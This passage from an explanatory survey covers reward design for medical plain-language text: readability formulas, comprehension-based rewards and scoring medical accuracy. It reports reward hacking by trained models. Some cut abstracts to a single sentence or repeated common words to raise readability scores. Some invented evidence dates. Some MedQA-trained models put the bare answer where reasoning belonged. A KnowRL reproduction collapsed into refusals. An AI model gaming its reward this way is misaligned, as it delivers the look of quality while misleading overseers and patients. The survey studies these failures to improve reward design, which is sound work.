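The model's texts were also much shorter. In 50 test samples they averaged 131 tokens, against 270 for the human summaries. The reward can't be the only cause, since the earlier system averaged 145 tokens without it. The model had previously learned to write very brief news summaries, which may have contributed. But the reward did little to keep the texts from being too short. A text half as long as the human summary can cover the same general topic, and so score as similar in meaning, while leaving out side effects or the size of a benefit.

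Several of the models that Phatak and colleagues compared also produced made-up facts, most commonly a statement that the evidence was current up to a certain date. Cochrane's human summaries often include such a statement but the abstracts don't, so the models learned to write one without having the date. The training data caused this error, but none of the three rewards penalized it. The relevance reward may have encouraged it, since a made-up date makes the text more similar to a human summary that contains a real one.

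Three experts rated 51 of the model's paragraphs from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.34 for fluency and 3.78 for factuality. Phatak and colleagues then compared the ratings with automatic metrics, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put the texts in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. For factuality, the correlation was −0.13 for SARI and −0.01 and −0.05 for two versions of ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the human summary. The highest correlation was only 0.38, for BARTScore, which uses a language model to judge the text.

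A designer relying on these metrics to check accuracy would have learned almost nothing from most of them. The comparison didn't include FKGL, and the experts didn't rate how easy the paragraphs were to read, so the study provides no human evidence that the lower grade made the text plainer. Phatak and colleagues conclude that future rewards need to account for factuality.

### A reward with no term for accuracy

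Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RephQA*, used a readability reward on the kind of question that patients ask. They collected 36,060 public health questions for training and 533 questions with expert-reviewed answers for testing. Their reward was

R = −(α × |grade − 6| + β × jargon share + γ × triviality flag)

with α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 50. The grade is FKGL. The jargon share is the percentage of terms in the answer that appear in a list from Harvard's medical dictionary, after public health experts had removed some entries. The triviality flag is 1 if an LLM judge decides that the answer is useless, for example because it only rephrases the question, and 0 otherwise.

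If the jargon share is measured in percentage points, an answer at grade 9 with 4% jargon gets −7, and one at grade 6 with 1% jargon gets −1. A useless answer loses another 50 points, so the model can't get a high reward by saying nothing in simple words. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. The reassuring reply about a blood pressure of 150/95 would probably pass the triviality check because it gives the patient a specific threshold, even though it's the wrong one. An earlier version of the paper describes accuracy as part of the reward, but the formula in the later version has no term for it.

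The fixed target of grade 6 is better than rewarding ever lower grades, because once an answer averages grade 6, shortening its sentences any more lowers the reward. Removing jargon is never penalized in this way, since the target for jargon is zero.

Qiu and colleagues also tried a version of GRPO that puts extra weight on medical terms. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Their version multiplies the jargon part of the reward, for each token, by

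w × T / (sum of w over all tokens)

where T is the number of tokens, and w is 3 for a token in a medical term and 1 for any other. Take an answer of 100 tokens, four of them jargon, with a jargon reward of −4. Its group averages −6 with a standard deviation of 2, so this answer uses less jargon than most. Its ordinary tokens get an advantage of about +1.1, but its four jargon tokens get about −2.6. The method therefore makes a drug name less likely even when it appears in one of the group's better answers.

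The training worked by its own measures. Across three models, the weighted version lowered the reading grade by 41.4% and the jargon share by 73.3%. One model, BioMistral, ended at grades between 4.2 and 5.5, below the target of 6. Removing long medical terms lowers both the jargon share and the grade, which may explain why BioMistral overshot.

The researchers measured accuracy separately. For each test question, a language model wrote a multiple-choice question about the content of the expert answer. Another model then tried to answer it using only what the trained model had written. This table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training with the extra weight on medical terms.

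| Model | Suggestions | Facts | Definitions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 72.3 → 64.8 | 71.6 → 68.0 | 91.0 → 85.1 | 76.8 → 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5 → 75.5 | 79.3 → 76.3 | 92.5 → 91.0 | 86.2 → 82.6 |
| BioMistral 7B | 67.9 → 69.8 | 66.9 → 62.1 | 86.6 → 82.1 | 76.1 → 71.7 |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases and rose in one, with an average drop of about four percentage points across all 12. Many of the changes are too small to mean much. Judging by the percentages, there were only 67 definition questions, so Qwen's 1.5-point drop there amounts to one question. The largest drop, Qwen's on suggestions, amounts to 16 of 159 questions.

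With ordinary GRPO the losses were smaller. Accuracy fell in eight cases, stayed the same in two and rose in two, both for BioMistral. Qiu and colleagues say accuracy was maintained, which fits BioMistral under ordinary GRPO but not Qwen, which lost 8.8 points on suggestions even without the extra weight.

A lower score on this test mostly means that an answer has lost content. If an answer keeps the fact in question but adds a false claim about something else, the test is unlikely to detect it. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about cholesterol became easier to read but left out the cholesterol drugs. The reward encourages this kind of omission. "Statins can lower your cholesterol" has an FKGL of about 10, and the drug name may also count as jargon. If the answer is still above grade 6, deleting that sentence improves both parts of the reward, and the remaining text can easily pass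 the triviality check.

Prompting a model for short, simple answers can lose content, just as reinforcement learning can. When the researchers instructed Qwen to answer in simple terms and about 63 tokens, without any training, its accuracy on suggestions fell from 85.5% to 69.8%. It also did worse than the trained versions on the other three types of question. Short, simple answers leave less room for content however a developer obtains them. But a developer can rewrite an instruction in a minute, whereas training makes the loss permanent.

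### Repairing the word and sentence rewards

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to rewrite scientific abstracts for the public, and tried to stop it from earning reward just by shortening them. In pilot runs, the only reward was the Automated Readability Index (ARI), which resembles FKGL but counts characters per word instead of syllables. The model often reduced abstracts to very short summaries, sometimes a single sentence.

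They fixed this by replacing the formula with two separate rewards. One favors common words, scoring each word by the logarithm of how often it appears in English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3. The other favors short sentences but has a much smaller weight, so that changing vocabulary can raise the total reward more than shortening sentences can.

Before reinforcement learning, the model's rewrites scored 15.5 on ARI and averaged 20.6 words per sentence. With ARI as the reward, the best usable version of the model scored 12.6. Its sentences averaged 16.4 words, but its words were hardly more common than before. With the two separate rewards, the best version scored 12.5, its sentences averaged 17.7 words, and its words were about 1.6 times as common as before. The two versions' ARI scores are almost equal, so the designers couldn't have used ARI to tell which one had dealt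 with the technical vocabulary.

The repaired reward remained fragile. When the researchers raised the weight on sentence length from 0.2 to 0.5, training collapsed within a few hundred steps. They also had to penalize the model for moving away from its starting version, because it could otherwise score well by repeating a frequent word such as "is". Even with the penalty, the readability scores often leveled off and then suddenly improved again, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was giving up meaning for easier words. They kept the version from just before the sudden improvement. They report that its rewrites stayed factually accurate, but they checked only 5% of the outputs by hand.

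Rewarding common words is particularly risky in medicine, because many of the words patients need are rare. Rahman and colleagues trained models to simplify web pages about digestive cancers, using a reward modeled on TESLEA's. They kept the parts for grade level and relevance but left out the one for common words, to avoid penalizing rare words that matter medically. They didn't train a version with that part, so the benefit of leaving it out is untested.

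The simplifications that nurses wrote for the study show why. They rewrote one sentence about screening for "precancerous polyps" and lowered its FKGL from 10.7 to 5.2. Their version begins, "Screening can help find growths in your colon or rectum called precancerous polyps," and the next sentence explains that doctors can remove them before they become cancer. The nurses kept the term and explained it because a patient may see it on a test result. A reward for common words would favor deleting the term.

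Leaving out the reward for common words doesn't fully protect such terms, because FKGL itself penalizes their syllables. The grade reward in this study also had no floor:

R = σ((6.5 − FKGL) / 6.5)

Here σ is the logistic function. A text at grade 13 gets a reward of 0.27, one at grade 6.5 gets 0.50 and one at grade 0 gets 0.73, so the model could always increase its reward by writing at a lower grade level. To get the model to simplify the way the nurses did, Rahman and colleagues combined the grade reward with a classifier trained to tell the nurses' sentences from the originals. The classifier was right about 75% of the time.

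With the classifier in the reward, Llama 3 8B matched the nurses' versions far better, scoring 55.0 out of 100 on SARI, compared with 20.4 when the second part of the reward was relevance. Yet its FKGL was 8.24, slightly higher than the original text's 8.11. The nurses' versions averaged 7.65, only half a grade below the originals, so much of what the nurses did to simplify the text barely changed the score.

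Three nurse practitioners who hadn't written any of the simplifications compared human and GPT-4 versions of 104 sentences in a blind review. GPT-4 had revised its versions using feedback on their Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL) and their similarity to the original, and they averaged grade 4.8. The reviewers found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 51% of cases and the human version easier in 38%. They preferred the human version for preserving the medical meaning in 55% of cases and GPT-4's in 10%.

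The best Llama model, trained with the grade reward and the classifier, averaged grade 7.7. In 84% of cases, the reviewers thought its version and the human one preserved the meaning equally well. The Llama model and GPT-4 differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the formula, and nurse practitioners can only estimate what patients understand. But a designer choosing between the two by FKGL would have picked GPT-4, whose simplifications more often lost some of the medical meaning.

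## What counts as the right complexity, and how can it be measured?

The right complexity for a text depends on who is reading it and why. A text can be too simple as well as too hard, so the lowest possible grade level is rarely the right one.

### One instruction, three readers

Suppose a doctor prescribes a liquid antibiotic for a child. A model has to write the dosing instruction for the pharmacist, the child's worried parent, and another parent who is learning English.

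| Reader | Instruction | FKGL |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Give 5 mL PO TID for 7 days. | −0.7 |
| Worried parent | Give your daughter one 5 ml spoonful three times a day for seven days. Finish the full week even if she seems better, because stopping early can let the infection come back. | 6.5 |
| Language learner | Give 5 ml in the morning, 5 ml in the afternoon and 5 ml at night. Do this every day for 7 days. Do not stop before day 7. | 2.0 |

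If a program counts each number and abbreviation as one syllable, it gives the pharmacist's version the lowest reading grade, even though few parents know that PO means "by mouth" and TID means "three times a day". The pharmacist can quickly read that version and check it against the prescription. The worried parent needs more words, because the child may seem well after two days and the parent has to know why to keep giving the medicine.

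Even these three labels are coarse. A Spanish-speaking parent will probably recognize "infection", which is "infección" in Spanish, but may not know the phrase "come back", which FKGL rates as easier.

The reader's purpose also determines what a text should contain. *PlainMedScale* (Brocai, Papagno and Ohta, 2026) collected German and English texts on the same medical topics at four levels of difficulty and found that a different purpose dominated at each level: reference for professionals, explanation for lay readers, support for decisions, and quick access to practical information. On appendicitis, the professional manual lists causes such as "lymphoid hyperplasia". A reader with stomach pain doesn't need that list, and the page from Britain's National Health Service says instead that something often gets stuck in the appendix, such as undigested food or "hard poo".

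A reward can express appropriate complexity as a range. If c is the measured complexity and the range runs from L to U, the reward could be

R = −max(0, L − c, c − U)

This reward is zero inside the range and falls as a text gets further above or below it. With grade limits of 5 and 8 for the worried parent, the three instructions get −5.7, 0 and −3.0. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier system with a similar reward, which penalized the distance between a target level and the level a separate model predicted for each sentence.

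A target range can't correct a faulty measure of c, and neither can the fixed target of grade 6 that Qiu and colleagues used. A text with periods inserted at random could also score within the range.

### Four kinds of measure

Designers can measure complexity in four main ways.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surface formula | Length of words and sentences, sometimes how common the words are | Whether the text explains its terms |
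| Proficiency scale | Grammar and vocabulary that a language learner can handle | Medical knowledge |
| Rating by a person or LLM judge | Explanations, order and assumed background | Whether the intended reader understood |
| Comprehension test | What a reader can answer after reading | Anything the questions leave out |

Formulas remain the default in research on plain-language summaries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) found that FKGL was the most common readability measure in the 18 papers they surveyed. They tested eight formulas on 60 summaries of scientific papers, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for ease of reading. FKGL had a correlation of only 0.16 with these ratings, and six of the eight formulas were below 0.3. The Dale-Chall formula, which accounts for word familiarity, had the highest correlation, at 0.37.

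One of the summaries helps to explain the low figures. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5, but most formulas rated it at college level or higher. It uses the name "acute respiratory distress syndrome", which raises the grade, and then explains that this is "a very serious lung disease", which helps readers in a way no formula can measure.

Cachola and colleagues had five language models rate the same summaries, and all five matched people's ratings better than any formula did. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with about 3% for FKGL. This result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers tried three prompts and reported the one that worked best on these summaries. But the models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may match people's ratings more closely.

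The choice of statistic also matters. On a measure that compares only the order of the summaries, Mistral 7B scored highest at 0.44, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.35. Order matters for GRPO because it compares answers within a group.

A much wider search among surface measures was no more successful. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, computed eight formulas and 1,066 other linguistic features for simplified English texts that human judges had rated for simplicity, fluency and preserved meaning. Among 600 simplified sentences, the strongest correlation between any feature and rated simplicity was about 0.22. Correlations with preserved meaning were as large as 0.43, mostly because judges thought sentences that had lost more words kept less of their meaning.

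The readability measures also correlated poorly with automatic simplification scores such as SARI. Cardon and Doğruöz conclude that the field needs a clear definition of what it is measuring. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, valid measures of the same attribute should agree. If formulas, ratings and simplification scores diverge this much, they probably measure different things, and a designer has to decide which to reward.

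Surface features can work very well when little varies except the wording. In *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored lines of dialogue for English learners by averaging eleven features, including FKGL, the depth of the grammatical structure and the share of words from an elementary school list. Three experts picked the harder line in each of the 4,950 possible pairs from a set of 100 lines. The combined score had a correlation of 0.95 with the experts' average verdict.

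In these textbook conversations, a speaker might ask "do you like meat?" or "do you have an affinity for meat?", and neither question requires specialist knowledge to understand. Understanding a text about lung disease does require such knowledge, and counting the text's words and clauses won't show whether the text supplies it.

A measure that works between two levels of difficulty can also fail at a third. In the German half of their collection, Brocai and colleagues found that only five of eleven measures, including a traditional German readability formula, worked across all four levels. The share of nouns failed because it was lower in the government's health pages than in the easier plain-language texts.

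### Levels made for language learners

The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) describes what learners can do at six levels. A1 beginners can use everyday expressions and answer simple personal questions, and A2 learners can manage short exchanges on routine matters. B1 and B2 are intermediate levels. C1 learners can understand long and demanding texts, and C2 is the most advanced level. The Council of Europe introduced the scale in 2001, and language teachers use it widely.

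CEFR gives a designer a target range, such as A2 for the parent who is learning English. But it describes learners, so someone still has to decide which texts suit each level. Xu and colleagues point out that the definitions are ambiguous, which makes precise control difficult. The scale also isn't designed to measure medical knowledge. A native speaker may have no trouble with C1 grammar and still not know what a beta blocker is.

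In *Can LLMs Control Readability?*, Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) defined levels A1 to C2 for Arabic using vocabulary lists, grammatical profiles and a model that predicts reading difficulty on a 19-level scale. The model's average prediction rose from 7.6 for A1 essays to 12.8 for C1, but only to 12.9 for C2, so this measure barely separates the top two levels. Most of the essays were synthetic, including all of those at A1 and C2. Essays by real learners would have a different limitation, because learners can often read more complex text than they can write.

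Models may also drift from the level a developer requests. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters as Spanish tutors at A1, B1 or C1. In each conversation, the same model also played the student, with a separate chat history. The study ran 30 conversations of nine turns for each model and level, 360 in all, and measured the tutors' messages with three Spanish readability formulas and several other scores.

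The levels were in the right order of difficulty, with A1 the easiest. But the tutors' messages generally grew longer and harder as the conversations went on, and the differences between levels shrank. According to the formulas, the C1 messages were still easy enough on average for Spanish schoolchildren, which suggests they were too simple for advanced learners.

The simulated student may have caused some of this drift, because it had no instructions to stay at any level and the tutor may have adapted to it. Larger and newer models may also hold a level for longer. Still, a designer who scores only the first reply would miss such drift, so the reward should cover later replies too.

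### What readers understand

Researchers can test understanding directly by asking people questions about a text they have read. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) points out that most studies of medical simplification have relied on readability formulas instead.

A large exception is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), which tested simplifications by Gemini models on 4,563 adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read original texts, simplified texts or both, and to answer questions either with the text in view or from memory. The 31 texts came from six subject areas, and each text had two questions with five options. The researchers excluded people with a background in the subject, because a pilot study had suggested that experts answer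 from what they already know.

Readers who could look at the text while answering got 48.2% of the questions right with the simplified versions, compared with 44.3% with the originals. For biomedical research articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. People who answered from memory did worse with both versions, but the overall gap stayed at about four points. Many of the simplified biomedical texts kept their technical terms and explained them. One describes emphysema as "a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs".

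Simplification also raised readers' confidence by 0.24 points and their ratings of how easy the task felt by 0.33 points, both on five-point scales. Confidence rose clearly even in areas where accuracy improved only modestly, and Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. Readers did worse on some questions after simplification, and the study was too small to tell whether this was chance or whether Gemini had distorted the information. The participants were also paid survey takers, who may read less carefully than the parent of a sick child.

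*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied health summaries adapted to individual readers. Fifty US adults without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary based on the conversation. After each summary, they answered comprehension questions and rated it on nine qualities, including simplicity and explanation.

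The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalized ones. Of the 50 participants, 27 scored higher with the personalized summaries and 13 scored lower. All nine ratings also rose, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. But the ratings barely correlated with comprehension scores, at most 0.08 in either direction. A reward based on these ratings would have carried almost no information about how well each person had understood.

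Personalization may not have caused the whole improvement. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped. The personalized summaries also differed in length and style, and participants had already discussed the topic with the chatbot.

To look for drawbacks, Chan and colleagues ran a separate test in which five language models wrote summaries with and without information about the reader. With a reader's profile, GPT-5.2 covered 56.4% of the questions that readers had asked, up from 42.5%. But the share of its added explanations that passed an automated check against medical literature fell from 64.2% to 50.9%. Some explanations that failed may still be true, since the check used only five retrieved excerpts. When the profile was written as a first-person story, Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, introduced or amplified biased framing of a protected group in 6.5% of its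 summaries.

### Comprehension as a reward

These results suggest rewarding a model for what readers learn from its text. Before training, a designer would write questions and an answer key for each prompt. For the antibiotic, one question might be "Your daughter feels well on day three. What should you do?" The model would write its instruction without seeing the questions. A reader would then answer them from the instruction alone, and the share of correct answers would be the reward.

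The answer key for a comprehension test has to come from the prescription or another trusted source. If a program wrote the questions and answers from the model's own text, an incorrect instruction to stop the antibiotic on day three could earn the full reward as long as the reader remembered it.

Readers may also know some answers already. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, therefore ask the same questions before and after reading, and compute two scores:

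gain = accuracy after − accuracy before

normalized gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

A reader whose score rises from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.3 and a normalized gain of 0.5, because the reader learned half of what was left to learn.

Real readers are too slow to score the millions of answers that training produces, so researchers have tried language models as readers.

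*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to summarize passages for a second model. The second model had to answer a question from the summary alone, and the reward measured how closely its answer matched the correct one. The first model could succeed by copying the whole passage, so the researchers tried penalizing length. The summaries then lost small grammatical words, presumably because the second model could answer without them. Penalizing text to which a language model assigned low probability, instead of long text, kept the grammar closer to normal. The researchers were studying how children acquire language and had hoped that the first model's grammar would improve, but it didn't.

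*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025) applies the idea to medicine, using simulated comprehension tests as the reward for a patient-education chatbot. Soós and colleagues were more cautious and used simulated readers only to select training examples. They tested 30 science and engineering students and adjusted the simulated readers to match the students' mix of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". They then trained a small model on the generated science articles from which the simulated readers had learned something.

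Real readers got 88.1% of the questions right after reading this model's articles, compared with 85.5% for the strongest automatic baseline. Normalized gain rose from 0.72 to 0.78, though the rise in raw gain was not statistically significant. The simulated readers correctly predicted which system would do better overall, but were poor at predicting on which topics. Soós and colleagues warn that using simulated readers directly as a reward could make a model overfit to the questions or to quirks of the simulation.

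Guessing is one source of error. A reader who understands nothing will get 1.5 out of six four-option questions right on average, and luck will often raise or lower the score by about one. GRPO would treat these chance differences as differences in quality. Averaging over several readers reduces the noise but multiplies the number of tests to run. An "I don't know" option helps only if readers use it, and Soós and colleagues' simulated readers never used it until the researchers built that behavior into the simulation.

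A more serious problem is that simulated readers can perform much better than the real readers they are meant to imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared them with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who answered 69% of reading questions correctly. Six language models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. A reward based on such scores would be near its maximum for almost any text, so it would provide little training signal.

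Balog and Bakken then limited the models' memory by having each one pick four facts from a text and answer the questions from those facts alone. This brought the most realistic model's average score within about three percentage points of the pupils'. But the difficulty of individual questions for that model correlated only 0.30 with their difficulty for pupils, compared with 0.90 between two groups of pupils. Dropping facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose the most important ones to keep.

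Limiting a simulated reader's memory doesn't give it a patient's gaps in vocabulary. A reader that can hold only four facts but knows every medical term would probably do better with a short, dense answer than with a longer one that explains its terms. Using that reader's performance as a reward could discourage the explanations that a real patient needs.

Some researchers have tried to limit a simulated reader's knowledge as well as its memory. *JRE-L* (2025) uses a smaller, weaker model as the reader and has it take notes on key terms. The notes exposed a problem that larger models had missed when they rated readability directly, with the unexplained phrase "low-cost paper-based microfluidic diagnostic tests". *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) selects each answer from an explicit record of what the learner remembers and misunderstands,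 instead of letting a language model answer freely.

Describing the reader in a prompt is less reliable. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 130 conversations in which simulated pupils broke their assigned knowledge limits at least once. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (2026), a paper on charts, argues that simulated readers may show which tasks are harder for less literate people but probably not how much harder.

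Even with a realistic reader, the reward only measures what the questions cover. If the questions about antibiotics always ask about the dose and the number of days, a model can earn the full reward without mentioning that a rash may be a sign of allergy. Varying the questions makes this gap harder to exploit, but someone with medical knowledge still has to decide what the questions should cover.

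Real readers can still provide a reference score. A designer would need about 2,400 independent answers per model version to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point improvement like the one in the Gemini study. That is practical for comparing a few saved versions during training.

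## How can medical accuracy be turned into a score?

Medical accuracy has several parts, and every scoring method measures some of them and misses others. Suppose a patient writes, "I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. I bumped my head on a cupboard last night and now I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" A model replies, "Ibuprofen relieves headaches. Adults can usually take 200 to 400 mg with food. A mild headache after a minor bump is common and usually passes."

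Every sentence is true, but the reply is dangerous. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it makes serious bleeding more likely. A person on warfarin also needs prompt medical assessment after a blow to the head, because even a minor one can cause bleeding inside the skull.

### The parts of medical accuracy

The reply does well only on the truth of its statements, which is one part of accuracy. It leaves out a danger the patient needs to know about, and its advice suits most adults but not this patient. These are separate failures, because a reply that recommended acetaminophen would suit a patient on warfarin better but could still fail to mention the head injury.

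Accuracy also requires honesty about uncertainty. "You don't have a bleed" would be a guess even if it were true, because nobody can rule out a bleed from a short message.

Advice should also agree with current guidance. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force encouraged many middle-aged and older men to take daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Since 2022, it has recommended that people aged 60 or over not start. A model can repeat the old advice accurately and still mislead a 65-year-old. Advice that follows a current guideline can also be wrong for a particular patient, such as one who is allergic to the recommended drug.

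### Rewarding exam answers

The easiest way to score medical accuracy is with exam questions. MedQA, a widely used dataset, contains multiple-choice questions from US medical board exams, with an answer key. The model reads a case and four options, writes out its reasoning, and gives the letter of its answer in a marked place. A program extracts the letter and compares it with the key. The reward is 1 if the letters match and 0 if they don't, and reinforcement learning trains the model on these rewards.

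This reward is verifiable, but it checks only the letter of the chosen answer. An exam version of the warfarin question might ask which painkiller is most suitable: aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen or acetaminophen. A model can get the full reward by picking acetaminophen without addressing the head injury, and random guessing would earn it a quarter of the time. Exam cases also include the facts that matter, whereas a real patient may not think to mention warfarin.

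The exam reward also discourages a model from admitting uncertainty. A model that is 40% sure of its best option scores 0.4 on average by guessing and 0 by saying it doesn't know. A designer can change this by rewarding the model for declining to answer. KnowRL, a method for training models on factual questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, guessing scores 2p − (1 − p) on average, which is more than the 1 point for declining only when p is above 2/3.

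Such a reward can be hard to balance. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce KnowRL in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Training collapsed into refusals whenever they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the preliminary supervised training.

A model can also earn the exam reward without reasoning in the way the designer wanted. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tackled two forms of this behavior that an earlier project had observed. In one, the model put its answer straight into the block reserved for reasoning. For a man with itchy, watery eyes, the entire "reasoning" was one sentence naming the right eye drops. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning outside the block, against the instructions. The researchers added a penalty for each:

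R = R_answer − 0.5 × P_early − 0.3 × P_format

R_answer is 1 for a correct letter in the correct format, 0 for a wrong letter in the correct format, and −1 if both are wrong. A program calculates P_early by comparing the meaning of the reasoning block with that of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity. P_format is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

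Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions. They tested both models on 200 other MedQA questions and on 200 health questions from another collection, MMLU-Pro. This table compares training with and without the penalties. The hacking rate is the share of responses that showed either behavior.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, MedQA | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
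| Qwen2.5, MMLU-Pro | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
| Llama 3.2, MedQA | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama 3.2, MMLU-Pro | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, but Llama barely changed on MedQA and got worse on the unfamiliar questions. Even on MedQA, Llama's hacking rate stayed above the 3% it had before any training. The hacking rate comes from the same checks as the penalties, so it can't detect a new trick that gets around them. Neither penalty depends on the medical content, so a model can fill the reasoning block with unsound arguments and still escape both, as long as it avoids the stock phrases.

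### Comparing an answer with a reference

Patients ask open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions, so the reward has to score free-text answers. One approach is to have an expert write a good answer in advance and reward the model for agreeing with it. Exact matching can mark correct answers wrong, because "acetaminophen", "paracetamol" and "Tylenol" are the same drug. *Med-R³* (2025) therefore uses a language model to grade each answer, giving 2 if it is fully correct, 1 if it is partly correct and 0 if it is incorrect.

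Under this scheme, an answer that lists several possibilities counts as partly correct if one of them is right, so listing can score higher than choosing one diagnosis. Suppose a model is 40% sure of its leading diagnosis and 90% sure that its top four include the right one. Naming only the leading diagnosis scores 0.8 on average, and listing all four scores 0.9. A doctor might welcome the list, but a patient may not know what to do with it.

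A reference answer gives the grader medical knowledge it may lack, which probably helps explain why Gunjal and colleagues got better results with one than without. But if the reference is wrong or out of date, the grades will be too. For example, if an expert wrote the reference on aspirin in 2009, a model that correctly follows the 2022 guidance loses reward. Training would push the model back toward the old advice and raise its score. A designer can reduce this risk by recording the guideline behind each reference and rewriting the reference when the guideline changes.

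An incomplete reference can cause a different problem by leaving correct advice unrewarded. Suppose the reference for the warfarin question is only "Avoid ibuprofen and take acetaminophen." A reply that adds "Have your head checked today" gets no credit for its most important sentence, and a strict grader may even mark it down for departing from the reference.

Even a current and complete reference is only one of many good answers. In *G-CARL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain medical reports to patients. They argue that several responses to the same report can be clinically acceptable, and they use physicians' answers as a guide to what a response should cover, not as a full definition of quality.

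### Checking each claim

Another approach is to compare each statement in an answer with medical sources, so no one has to write a reference answer. This approach has four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each make one assertion and make sense on their own. For example, *MedAgent-R1* (2026) splits "Metformin is first-line and reduces HbA1c by 1–1.5%" into two claims, one about which diabetes drug to try first and one about its effect on blood sugar.
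2. A search program looks for evidence on each claim in guidelines, drug labels, textbooks or the web.
3. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. Some systems separate claims that the evidence refutes from claims it leaves uncertain.
4. A program computes the share of claims that the evidence supports.

The method comes from *FActScore* (2023), which defines the score of an answer as

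score = number of supported claims / total number of claims

The result depends on the chosen source of evidence, since one source may support a claim that another doesn't mention.

The dangerous reply about ibuprofen gets a perfect score because good sources support everything in it. *MedSNIP* (2026), a collection of medical answers fact-checked by people, addresses part of this problem by labeling whether claims are correct, both in general and in the patient's context. For example, "Adults can usually take 200 to 400 mg" would be correct in general but wrong for someone on warfarin.

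*MedSNIP* also points out that splitting a sentence of the form "A because B" into separate claims can hide an error in the link between them. For example, "Take acetaminophen, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" splits into sound advice and a true fact. But the main reason to avoid ibuprofen here is bleeding, so a patient with normal blood pressure might wrongly conclude that ibuprofen is fine. *MedSNIP* recommends checking short passages that keep such links intact.

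### Why the share of true claims is not enough

Suppose one reply to the warfarin question makes two claims, both correct: ibuprofen can cause bleeding, and acetaminophen is an alternative. A longer reply makes ten claims. It adds that the patient needs an assessment today, lists the warning signs of a bleed, and says not to stop the warfarin without advice, but it gets one minor detail wrong. The short reply scores 2/2 (1.00) and the longer one scores 9/10 (0.90), so the short reply earns a higher reward even though it doesn't mention the assessment.

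*FActScore* acknowledges this limit. The score measures precision (the share of claims that are correct) but not recall (the share of relevant facts that the answer includes). Amatya and colleagues saw an extreme case when they tested five methods of training for factuality. FAITH, whose reward favored very short answers, produced biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims each, yet it had the highest precision of any model in the comparison, at 37.4%.

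Researchers have added coverage to the reward in different ways. Xie and colleagues estimate K, the number of valid claims an informative answer should contain, for each case. They then combine precision P with coverage C:

C = min(valid claims / K, 1)

R = 2PC / (P + C)

This harmonic mean is low if either precision or coverage is low. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead adds 1 to the number of claims in the denominator, originally to avoid dividing by zero. This table applies the formulas to the two replies about warfarin, assuming K is 8.

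| Reward | Short reply (2 of 2) | Longer reply (9 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported / total | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Supported / (total + 1) | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Harmonic mean of precision and coverage | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Adding 1 is enough to reverse the ranking, but its effect fades as answers get longer.

Both corrections count claims regardless of importance. An answer could reach the target of 8 with eight correct claims about acetaminophen and never mention the head injury. To catch that omission, the designer needs a list of the claims a good answer must contain. *MedAgent-R1* has physicians write such lists, and *MedProbeBench* (2026) extracts them from clinical guidelines. *MedProbeBench* also merges repeated claims, so an answer can't get credit twice for the same point.

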